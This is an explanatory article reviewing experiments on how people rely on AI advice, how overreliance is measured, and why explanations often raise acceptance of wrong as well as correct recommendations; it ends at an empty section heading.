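# Why explanations lead people to accept AI advice whether it is right or wrong

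## How acceptance of AI advice is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. A doctor may see a program's suggested diagnosis, or a judge may see a program's estimate of whether a defendant will offend again. Many of these systems also show a reason for the answer, which their designers hope will help people spot mistakes. But experiments have often found that people who see a reason accept the answer more often, including when the answer is wrong. Experimenters have measured acceptance in several ways, and the strength of this evidence depends on which measure they used.

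In one trial that Bansal, Wu and colleagues describe in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), an online worker reads a book review and decides whether it is mostly positive or mostly negative. An AI system called Marvin labels the review positive with 62.7% confidence, and the screen highlights the first sentence, which is the most positive, in support of that label. Because Marvin's confidence is low, the screen also highlights the most negative sentence as a counter-argument. The review ends negatively, and Marvin's label is wrong. After answering, the worker learns immediately whether the answer was right, earns five cents if it was, and moves on to the next of 50 reviews. Another group of workers saw only the highlights supporting Marvin's label, and another saw the label and confidence without highlights.

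Marvin's label is a recommendation, or advice, meaning an answer that an AI proposes for one case and that a person may adopt or reject. The highlighted sentence is an explanation, meaning anything on the screen that serves as a reason for the recommendation. A worker who presses the positive button follows wrong advice, which researchers call overreliance. Underreliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance usually means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

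A person and an AI reach complementary performance when they are more accurate together than either is alone. In a second task, with beer reviews, the AI, Marvin, labelled 84% of the reviews correctly and workers without help labelled 82% correctly, while workers who saw Marvin's label and confidence reached 89%. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the pair outperforms both the person and the AI, so the phrase can mean different things in different papers.

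Explanations in these experiments take a few common forms. For text, they usually highlight words. A technique such as LIME estimates how strongly each word pushed the model towards its answer, and the screen colours the words accordingly. For data in tables, the display shows how much each feature counted, for example which facts about a house most affected its estimated price. A third form is the written rationale. Bansal and colleagues found no automatic method that produced reasonable explanations for questions from the American law school admission test, so one of them shortened the explanations in a preparation book to two sentences at most. The book had none for the incorrect options, so the researcher wrote supporting arguments for those in the same tone and at the same length. Participants who received a wrong recommendation therefore saw an argument as well written as the one for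 the right answer.

### Advice in view, or an answer first

The Marvin trial shows workers the advice from the start, so the researchers know the advice and the final answer but not what each worker would have chosen without Marvin. They therefore assign people at random to work alone, see recommendations, or see recommendations with explanations. Because random assignment makes the groups similar, a difference between the last two groups in how often they follow wrong advice measures the effect of the explanations, though it doesn't show which individual decisions changed.

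In other experiments, participants answer before they see the AI's advice. Researchers took this procedure from older work on advice between people, where it is called the judge-advisor system because a "judge" decides and an "advisor" offers an opinion. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical sequence. A participant reads a profile of a person, makes a prediction with two possible answers, and rates their own confidence from 1 to 7. The AI's prediction then appears with an explanation in ordinary language, and the participant has to pick out the features that the AI highlighted. Finally, the participant predicts and rates confidence again, and the researchers compare the two answers. Having to pick out the features makes sure that people read the explanation, which they might not do outside an experiment.

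In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments. Twenty asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's advice, and four showed the advice from the start, with some doing both. The share that asked for an answer first is probably lower in the field as a whole, because they selected papers for their measures of appropriate reliance, and several of those measures require a first answer. The Marvin experiment, for example, is not among the 22.

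Whether people see the advice before or after giving a first answer can also change what they do. Earlier experiments cited in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found better accuracy and less overreliance when the advice came after a first answer. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) suggests that this order may also increase underreliance, since people who have already worked out an answer may hold on to it against good advice. Fogliato and colleagues had people estimate whether defendants would be re-arrested and found no clear difference in accuracy between the two orders. Guo, Wu and colleagues reanalysed those data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) and think the conclusion should be re-examined, because the best attainable score differed between the two conditions. Comparisons of how often people follow advice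 are safest within a single design.

### What a first answer adds

With a first answer on record, every decision in a task with two options falls into one of eight rows.

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Agreement from the start |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Person drops an answer that both had given |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
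| Wrong | Right | Right | Person follows correct advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Person rejects wrong advice |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Person drops an answer that both had given |
| Right | Right | Right | Agreement from the start |

Only the four middle rows, where the first answer and the advice differ, give information about reliance. If a worker first answers "negative", Marvin also proposes "negative", and the final answer stays "negative", the record is the same whether the worker always follows Marvin or always ignores Marvin. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) excludes such cases for this reason. Schemmer and colleagues exclude them too, and add that it is doubtful whether the word "reliance" applies when the final answer differs from both the first answer and the advice. Agreement can still affect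 people, for example by making them surer of a mistake, but that would show up in their confidence ratings and not in their answers.

The first and fifth rows of the table both end with wrong advice and a wrong final answer. Researchers using the advice-in-view design do not record a first answer, so they cannot tell whether the AI misled a person or the person would have made the same mistake alone. Any raw count of overreliance is therefore too high, because it includes people who would have been wrong anyway. Researchers can still measure the effect of explanations by comparing randomly assigned groups, since both groups should contain about as many of these people.

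Schemmer and colleagues measure reliance with two ratios. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switched to the correct answer when their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. Relative self-reliance is the share in which people kept their answer when it was right and the advice was wrong. Someone who always judged correctly between their own answer and the advice would score 1 on both. In their experiment, 199 people tried to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones, half of them with highlighted words beside the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them, a difference well within the range of chance. With or without highlights, people whose first answer was right gave it up for wrong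 advice in roughly three out of ten such cases.

Guo and colleagues use a single figure, the probability that the person's decision matches the AI's recommendation, given that the person and the AI had first disagreed:

reliance level = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own answer)

This definition also works when a question has more than two options. A person and an AI can then both be wrong in different ways, so the eight rows no longer cover every case. When the answer is a number, researchers can instead measure how far people move towards the advice, which is called the weight of advice.

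### Why one agreement rate is not enough

The simplest measure of acceptance is the share of all cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's advice. Eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report this agreement rate. It combines two rates that should be reported separately. The rate of following correct advice is the share of cases with correct advice in which the person's final answer matches it. The rate of following wrong advice is the same share for cases with wrong advice.

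| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed (out of 80) | 64 (80%) | 56 (70%) |
| Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | 6 (30%) | 14 (70%) |
| All advice followed (out of 100) | 70 (70%) | 70 (70%) |

Both groups agree with the AI 70% of the time, but group A is far better at telling good advice from bad. Group B follows good and bad advice at the same rate. If each question has two possible answers, group A gets 78 right and group B gets 62.

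Measures of appropriate reliance can have the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that based its advice on several kinds of data. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the researchers separated the cases, the effect of explanations on whether participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice about as often without explanations (40.0%) as with them (37.7%). The researchers caution against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong.

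The rate on wrong advice is harder to estimate than the rate on correct advice because a decent AI makes few mistakes. Marvin was wrong on eight of the 50 book reviews, so each worker's rate rests on eight decisions. To get more cases of wrong advice, Schemmer and colleagues picked 16 reviews for each participant so that their model, which was 86% accurate overall, was wrong on half of them. This gives as much evidence on wrong advice as on correct advice, but the advice participants saw was right only half the time. They had no accuracy figure from which to learn this, and they got feedback only on two practice reviews.

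Overreliance percentages also depend on the denominator. Raees and Papangelis divide the number of correct first answers that people abandon for wrong advice by all cases of initial disagreement. Schemmer and colleagues divide it by only the disagreements in which the person was initially right. If a person disagrees with the AI ten times, is initially right in four of those cases, and switches to the AI's answer in two of the four, overreliance is 20% by the first formula and 50% by the second.

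Guo and colleagues' deeper objection to the usual definition of appropriate reliance is that it judges each decision by its outcome. Someone who follows an adviser that is right nine times in ten will sometimes follow it into an error, and the definition counts that as overreliance even if following the adviser was a sensible policy. The definition can also conflict with what overall performance suggests about reliance. Pairs of people and AIs often do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people rely on the AI too little. Yet when researchers apply the case-by-case definition to the same results, most of the loss seems to come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people rely on it too much.

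One way to measure reliance is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, and to split how much worse they do into two parts. One part comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and the other, called discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. For example, two people may each side with the AI in half of the cases where they disagree with it, one choosing the cases where the AI is more likely to be right and the other choosing at random. They follow the AI equally often, so only their discrimination loss differs.

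### Trust ratings and behaviour

All of these measures record what people do. Many experiments also or instead measure how people feel about the AI. Participants rate their agreement with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", or rate their satisfaction and the AI's usefulness. Trust in this sense is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues describe a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that taking the advice is the best available choice.

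Researchers often confuse trust, which is an attitude, with reliance, which is a behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) recommends questionnaires for studying attitudes and observation for studying behaviour, and warns that researchers who use one method to study the other may misinterpret their findings. A survey of the field, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), found that researchers use self-reported trust more often than any other measure. In a well-known experiment on fake hotel reviews, Lai and Tan reported as "trust" the rate at which participants accepted the AI's recommendations.

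In studies that measured both, people's stated attitudes towards AI advice were related to whether they followed it, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance on the AI correlated with actually following its advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in following. In an experiment cited in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), radiologists rated identical advice lower when it carried an AI label, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. In the hotel-review experiment of Schemmer and colleagues, the highlights led people to follow correct advice nine percentage points more often, while average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them.

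Ratings of usefulness have the same limits. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, 57% of workers judging beer reviews called the AI's help useful when they saw only its label and confidence. When they also saw highlights that a researcher had picked by hand, 70% called it useful, but their accuracy was no better.

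## Accuracy gains that come from following a better model

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations help people make better decisions. People who had an AI's recommendations and explanations were more accurate than people working alone, on tasks such as spotting fake reviews and predicting which borrowers would default. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues reviewed eight of these experiments and noticed that the AI alone had been more accurate than the people it assisted. For one of the eight, on quiz questions, they could report only that the AI outperformed top players. The table shows their figures for the other seven.

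| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Correct answers | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews, another study | Correct answers | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 | Correct answers | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition | Correct answers | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Loan defaults | Rescaled forecasting score | 0 | 1 | 0.682 |
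| Risk of low blood oxygen | Area under the curve | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| House prices | Average error (lower is better) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

The loan score runs from 0 for the person alone to 1 for the AI alone. The area under the curve is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the problem than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. In all seven rows, the person with the AI did better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, so leaving the decision to the AI would have been the most accurate choice.

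The table is also weaker evidence for explanations than it looks, because it compares people who had no help with people who had an AI. The recommendations could account for the whole gain. Three of the original papers also have a group that saw recommendations alone, which shows what the explanations added:

- On fake hotel reviews, Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, found that explanations did raise accuracy. But the 74.6% in the table comes from a group that saw no explanation, only the AI's answer and a statement of its accuracy. The best group with explanations reached 72.5%.
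- On incomes, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found no gain from explanations.
- On house prices, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that people did about equally well whether or not they could see how the model worked.

### What blind following adds

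Even a real gain from explanations, like the one on hotel reviews, doesn't show that people got better at judging the AI's advice. Suppose that a person working alone gets a share h of cases right and the AI gets a share a right. The person adopts the AI's answer in a share s of cases, chosen at random, and keeps their own answer in the rest. Their accuracy is then

accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × h

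and subtracting h gives the gain over working alone:

gain = s × (a − h)

A person can make this gain without being able to tell good advice from bad. The gain is positive whenever the AI is more accurate than the person, but it never raises the person's accuracy above the AI's. Blind following therefore produces the same pattern as the table, in which the accuracy of the person with the AI falls between that of the person alone and that of the AI alone.

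In the first hotel-review row, the AI scores 35.9 points higher than the unaided person, and the person gains 23.5 points with the AI's help, so s is 23.5 / 35.9, or about 0.65. A worker who copied the AI's answer on a random 65% of the reviews and judged the rest unaided would also have scored 74.6%. The same calculation gives 0.61 for the other hotel-review study, 0.80 for incomes and 0.97 for nutrition.

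In the beer reviews from the previous section, workers alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Someone who copied the AI on 65% of those reviews would gain 1.3 percentage points (0.65 × 2). An experimenter would need more than ten thousand judgements in each group to detect that gain reliably. If the AI were right only 75% of the time, copying it equally often would lower the person's accuracy by about 4.6 points. The same behaviour can therefore look like a large benefit, no benefit or a loss, depending on how good the AI is compared with the people in the experiment.

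By the same formula, people who copy a better AI at random can't be more accurate than the AI. Workers who saw the AI's label and confidence on the beer reviews, but no explanations, scored 89%, five points above the AI. They must have been combining their own judgement with the AI's.

A score below the AI's doesn't prove that people followed blindly, though. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates how much accuracy can vary among people who follow an AI equally often. In its example, an AI is right in 66.7% of cases and a person follows it in 66.7% of cases. If there are two possible answers, the person gets every case right by rejecting the advice exactly when it is wrong, but only a third right by rejecting only correct advice. The range narrows as people follow the AI more often. Someone who follows this AI in 95% of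 cases scores between 61.7% and 71.7%, and someone who always follows it gets the AI's score. Researchers need to know which advice people followed to find out where in the range they fall, and why.

Bansal and colleagues suggest two reasons why the early experiments gave people little chance to beat the AI. When an AI is much more accurate than a person, the person may make nearly all of the AI's mistakes and many others, which leaves few AI mistakes for the person to catch. The task setup, including the payment and whether the AI's confidence is visible, may also push people towards a simple rule such as always trusting the AI.

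### Fake hotel reviews

Lai and Tan's experiment had the largest accuracy gap between people and AI in the table. It used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half of them genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and half invented by online workers for an earlier study. Lai and Tan trained a simple model, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, on 80% of the reviews. It correctly labelled 87% of the remaining 320 as genuine or invented. New online workers, 80 in each group, then judged 20 of those 320 reviews each. They earned five cents per review and a 40% bonus for each correct answer.

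| What workers saw with the review | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1% |
| The AI's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The label and shaded words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The shading marked the ten words with the largest weights, with the darkest blue for the heaviest. It didn't show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or towards "deceptive", because Lai and Tan had designed it for a version of the task that hid the AI's label. It still added 10.6 points to the accuracy of workers who saw the label. In the formula, that gain is equivalent to s rising from 0.30 to 0.60. On the beer reviews, the same rise in s would have added 0.6 points.

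Lai and Tan also shaded the same number of words at random for another group. Workers with the real shading gave the same answer as the AI in 78.7% of cases, compared with 73.4% for workers with random shading. Both groups followed the AI significantly more often than workers who saw the label alone. Lai and Tan conclude that even irrelevant details can make people trust an AI more. But they also take the difference between the two groups as a sign that workers got something useful from the real shading.

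That difference shows only that workers followed the AI more often. The evidence that the real shading made them follow it more selectively is poor. In every group that saw a label, workers followed correct labels more often than wrong ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the five groups, the one that read the accuracy statement and the one that saw random shading. It wasn't significant in the group that saw the real shading, which followed the AI more often than the group with random shading.

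Lai and Tan falsely told some workers that the AI was about 50% accurate, which is no better than chance. These workers still followed the AI more often than workers who had read no accuracy statement. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that the AI "is correct 5 out of 10 times", so many workers seem to have responded to the presence of a number without working out what it meant.

Lai and Tan presented the result as good news, with reservations. They thought that shaded words could raise accuracy almost as much as a strong claim about the AI's accuracy while leaving people freer to decide for themselves, and that workers could tell, to some extent, when the AI was wrong. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the same results, all the additions made workers more willing to accept the AI's label whether it was right or wrong, and that this was bound to raise the workers' scores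 because the AI was so much more accurate than they were.

### A smaller gap between person and AI

Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid this problem. Online workers read eight facts about a person from the 1994 American census, such as age, occupation and marital status, and judged whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. To bring the workers' accuracy closer to the AI's, the screen also showed how many people in ten with each attribute earned that much, and the workers did 20 practice cases with feedback. In the next 40 cases, they answered first, saw the AI's answer, and then chose between the two. They gained five cents for a correct final answer and lost two cents for a wrong one. The researchers picked equal numbers of cases from each band of the AI's confidence, which included more cases where the AI was unsure and lowered its accuracy from 84% to 75%.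 Workers alone scored about 65%.

One version of the screen showed workers how often the AI was right on similar people, for example eight times out of ten. These workers took the AI's answer more often when it was confident, as designers want, but their final accuracy was no better. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the same cases were hard for both the workers and the AI. The workers usually agreed with the AI already when it was confident, and their own answers were no better than the AI's when it was unsure. People can therefore get better at judging when to follow an AI without making more correct decisions, if they have no better answer of their own when they reject its advice.

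A second experiment tested explanations, shown as a bar chart of whether each of the eight facts pushed the AI towards predicting a high or low income. Workers who saw the chart switched to the AI's answer about as often as workers who saw the answer alone (p = 0.66), and they switched equally often whether the AI was confident or not. Their accuracy was, if anything, slightly lower.

This is one of the early experiments that found no rise in following, but it is weak evidence because only nine people saw the explanations, and Zhang and colleagues compared them with two other groups of nine. Even if the chart had raised s by 0.3, as the shading seems to have done for hotel reviews, accuracy would have risen by less than four points, which is about how much two groups this small would differ by chance. The number of switches measures following more directly, and it did not rise, but with so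 few people only a large rise would have been detectable.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest why the chart didn't help. In theory, a reader could work out the AI's confidence from it, because orange and blue bars that nearly cancel out mean that the AI is unsure. They suspect that people without training in machine learning instead just check whether the longest bars make sense. In the examples they show, marital status is the main reason for predicting a high income, which looks sensible whether the AI is sure or not.

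### Following rates for correct and wrong advice

The formula s × (a − h) gives the gain that deference produces, where deference means following advice more often without telling correct advice from wrong any better. To check whether a particular gain came from deference, researchers need the two following rates from the previous section. In a task with two possible answers, a person is right when they follow correct advice and when they reject wrong advice. If a is again the AI's accuracy, then

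accuracy = a × (rate of following correct advice) + (1 − a) × (1 − rate of following wrong advice)

and when something on the screen changes the two rates, accuracy changes by

a × (rise in following correct advice) − (1 − a) × (rise in following wrong advice)

With more than two options, someone who rejects wrong advice may still choose another wrong answer, so the second part of the sum is no longer exact.

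In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy in advance, so that it was right about 12 of the 16 cars each participant saw. The 240 participants looked at photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already determined the correct answers. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second also saw separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with its own explanation.

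The group with the most on the screen followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the group with the least. It also followed wrong advice more often, 64.6% of the time compared with 56.2%. The formula gives an accuracy gain of 0.75 × 9.6 − 0.25 × 8.4 = 5.1 points, which matches the measured difference between the groups (66.9% and 61.8%).

The fourth group saw separate verdicts as well as explanations, so comparing these two groups doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. The effect of an explanation alone is the 2.1-point gain from the previous section, between people who saw only the overall verdict and people who also saw an explanation. Both following rates also rose in that comparison, but by less.

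| What participants saw | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

The gap between the two rates is a simple measure of discrimination. It is almost the same with the overall verdict alone (11.6 points) as with an explanation added (11.9 points), even though accuracy went up. Among people who saw the separate verdicts, the gap was 4.3 points wider with explanations than without. But each participant saw only four cars that the AI had got wrong, or 240 judgements per group, and chance could easily produce a 4.3-point difference with so few. The researchers' own tests, described in the previous section,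 also found no measurable difference, but they can't rule out a small improvement in discrimination.

The size of the gain also depends on the AI. Suppose that people followed correct advice 9.6 points more often and wrong advice 8.4 points more often, as in the used-car experiment, but with AIs of different accuracy:

| AI's accuracy | Change in the person's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 90% | +7.8 points |
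| 75% | +5.1 points |
| 50% | +0.6 points |
| 40% | −1.2 points |

### Plotting one rate against the other

A graph makes it easier to see the difference between following more advice and discriminating better between correct and wrong advice. The horizontal axis shows the rate of following correct advice, the vertical axis shows the rate of following wrong advice, and each group of people is one point. Groups that follow both equally often lie on the diagonal, as Group B from the previous section does at 70% for each. Group A, which followed 80% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice, is far below it. A change that moves a group up and to the right, parallel to the diagonal, makes people follow more advice without changing the gap between the two rates. People discriminate better when their group moves right or down, away from the diagonal.

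*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* includes a graph of this kind, with the vertical axis showing how often people rejected wrong advice. Between the group shown the least on screen and the group shown the most, the rate of following wrong advice rose 0.88 points for every point that the rate of following correct advice rose. A one-for-one rise would run parallel to the diagonal, so the change was close to a general increase in following advice, whether right or wrong.

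Accuracy can be drawn on the same graph as a set of parallel lines, each joining the points where people would be right equally often. If the AI is right 75% of the time, each line rises three points for every point it moves to the right, because correct advice is three times as common as wrong advice. A group that moves up parallel to the diagonal therefore becomes more accurate. If the AI is right half the time, the lines are parallel to the diagonal, so following the AI more often doesn't improve accuracy unless people also get better at telling right advice from wrong. This is an advantage of the sample in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, where the AI was wrong on half of the reviews.

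Lai and Tan published the rates at which people followed correct and wrong AI labels only as bars in a chart, but the rates can be worked out for the group that saw the real shading. Those workers matched the AI's label in 78.7% of cases and were right in 72.5%. The two figures differ only because of the 13% of reviews that the AI got wrong, where following the label adds to the first figure and rejecting it adds to the second. The 6.2-point difference therefore means that workers followed wrong labels in about 9.6% of all cases and rejected them in about 3.4%. They followed roughly 74% of the wrong labels and 79% of the correct ones. A worker who copied the AI on a random 60% of the reviews and guessed the rest would have followed about 80% of both. The real workers were a little more selective than that, but most of their 21-point gain over people working alone came from following an AI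 that was much better than they were.

### Visible models and large errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested a different kind of explanation and found a pattern that deference doesn't explain. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. Some saw only the model's price, while others also saw how the model calculated it, for example by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The model used either two features or eight, and the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same price after rounding, so only the presentation differed.

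On typical apartments, people followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the complex, hidden one, although the researchers had expected them to. This was true of how far people's estimates were from the model's price and, in the third experiment, of how far they moved from a first estimate towards that price. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights stayed slightly further from the model than the others. In both, people with any version of the model made smaller errors on typical apartments than people without one, but larger errors than the model itself. The house-price row of the table at the start of this section therefore shows the gain from seeing the model's price, which was about as large when the weights were hidden.

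The visible weights did make a difference on apartments that the model got badly wrong. The model priced one apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. On the graph, this would be a move almost straight up, where people follow wrong advice more but correct advice no more, which lowers accuracy however good the AI is. The match isn't exact, because these are estimates in dollars and the model also made smaller errors on the typical apartments.

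Only the third experiment, in which people made their own estimates for all the apartments before they saw the model, didn't show the effect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from how strange the apartment was, and that estimating first had made them look at it properly. They tested this idea in the fourth experiment with a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't. With it, the two groups did not differ significantly.

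## Experiments in which explanations raised acceptance of wrong advice

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with an AI that was about as accurate as the people it advised. People gain almost nothing by copying such an AI, so explanations could help only by improving their judgment of when to follow it. The explanations brought no measurable benefit. On two of the three tasks, people who saw them were right more often when the AI was right and wrong more often when it was wrong. In two later experiments with explanations from language models, people also followed the AI more without deciding better. In all three experiments, the evidence on overall accuracy is firmer than the evidence on wrong advice.

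### An AI as accurate as its users

Workers in Bansal and colleagues' experiment sorted 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews into positive and negative, or answered 20 four-option questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers first measured how well workers did without help. For the review tasks, they then picked 50 clear-cut reviews on which their model was about as accurate as the workers. The model also turned out to be about as accurate as people on the LSAT questions.

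| Task | Cases per worker | People alone (early test) | AI alone | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% | 8 |
| Book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% | 8 |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 67% | 65% | 7 |

They recruited 1,626 online workers: 566 for the beer reviews, 552 for the book reviews and 508 for the LSAT questions. After removing people who failed a screening test or answered suspiciously fast, they had about 100 in each group. The groups differed in what they saw beside each case:

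- nothing
- the AI's answer and its confidence
- the answer, the confidence and an explanation of that answer
- the answer, the confidence and explanations of the AI's two most likely answers
- the answer, the confidence and an "adaptive" explanation, which covered two answers when the AI was unsure and one answer otherwise

In the review tasks, the explanations were words selected by LIME, and another group saw adaptive highlights that a researcher chose by hand. In the LSAT task, every explanation was a short argument written by a person.

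The adaptive version came out of a pilot on beer reviews, with 50 workers in each group and a simpler model. In the pilot, highlights supporting the AI's label slightly improved workers' answers when the label was right and made them worse when it was wrong. This effect was smaller for workers who also saw highlights for the opposite label, presumably because the counter-argument led them to keep reading. Bansal and colleagues therefore showed the counter-argument only when the AI's confidence was below its median of about 89%, where mistakes were more likely. In both the beer and the book reviews, seven of the AI's eight wrong labels fell below this threshold and so appeared with the counter-argument.

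The pay for the review tasks discouraged workers from simply copying the AI. Besides five cents for each correct answer, workers earned 50 cents if they got over 90% right and a dollar if they got over 95% right. Someone who always copied the AI would score 84% and miss both bonuses. The LSAT pay discouraged copying less. Workers earned 30 cents per correct answer, with bonuses for reaching 30%, 50% and 85%, and someone who always copied the AI would score 65% and pass the first two thresholds.

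### Accuracy with and without explanations

People who saw the AI's answer and confidence beat both the AI and unaided workers on all three tasks. They did 2.2% better than unaided workers on book reviews and 20.1% better on the LSAT questions.

Adding explanations did not improve scores. Workers on the beer task who saw highlights for the AI's label scored 88%, one point below those who saw only the label and confidence. The table gives the p-value for each comparison with the group that saw only the answer and confidence. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

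| Task | Explanation of the AI's answer | Adaptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Book reviews | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| LSAT questions | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The beer-review experiment was probably large enough to find a benefit. Workers' scores varied by only five or six points around the average, so with about 100 people per group, the one-point difference has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus a point and a half. Any benefit from the highlights was probably less than a point.

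Better explanations didn't help either. Workers in the pilot had complained that the highlights sometimes made no sense, so the researchers added hand-picked phrases. Workers who saw these scored about the same as workers who saw LIME's highlights (p = 0.19 for beer and 0.43 for books).

### When the AI was wrong

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments with beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

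On the beer reviews, which had two possible answers, this means workers followed wrong labels more often. On the LSAT questions, which had four options, some workers may have chosen a wrong answer other than the AI's.

On the book reviews, by contrast, workers who saw the AI's label explained did 5% better when the AI was wrong than workers who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and so learned to rely on it less. This fits a sample of workers' written answers about how they had used the AI, in which 30% of the book-review workers said they mostly ignored it, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for LSAT questions. But the researchers also write that the AI's errors resembled people's own errors more on book reviews than on the other tasks, which would make them harder to spot. The reversal therefore has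 no settled explanation and may be due to chance.

This split is weaker evidence than the comparison of overall accuracy. The researchers charted it with confidence intervals but reported no statistical test. None of their four formal hypotheses was about wrong advice, although the pilot had already shown the same pattern on beer reviews. Everyone in a task also saw the same mistakes, 23 across the three tasks. When about 100 workers each judge eight wrong labels, a group makes some 800 decisions. That averages out differences between workers but not the peculiarities of those eight reviews. If LIME happened to find persuasive words in a few of them, the result for wrong advice could look quite different with another eight reviews.

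The AI's small number of mistakes also explains why the harm barely affects overall accuracy. If workers on the beer task followed wrong labels ten percentage points more often, their overall accuracy would fall by only 1.6 points, and following correct labels two points more often would offset that loss.

The adaptive explanations seemed to work partly as their designers intended, since people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure. But the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews in the less confident half, so a worker who became more doubtful about all of them would reject more correct labels than wrong ones. To benefit from the counter-argument, workers had to identify the seven wrong labels, and as a group they did not do this well enough to raise their score.

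### What the baseline already told workers

In all of these comparisons, the baseline group could see the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues chose this baseline because most models can produce a confidence score and earlier research suggested that showing uncertainty helps people decide. They had also adjusted the scores on the review tasks to match how often the model was right. Most of the mistakes were in the less confident half, so people could already use the scores to tell which labels were more likely to be wrong.

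Their experiment therefore measured the effect of adding an explanation to a recommendation that already came with a useful confidence score. It did not test adding one to a bare recommendation, which is what people see in many real systems. The effect could be smaller there, since there would be no low confidence score for the explanation to outweigh, or larger, since people would have nothing else to judge the advice by.

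The highlights also appeared on the review text itself, and Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the advice first makes independent thought very difficult. The LSAT screen put the AI's answer and argument in a separate panel, and more of the LSAT workers said they used the AI to check an answer they had already reached.

### Rationales at three levels of persuasiveness

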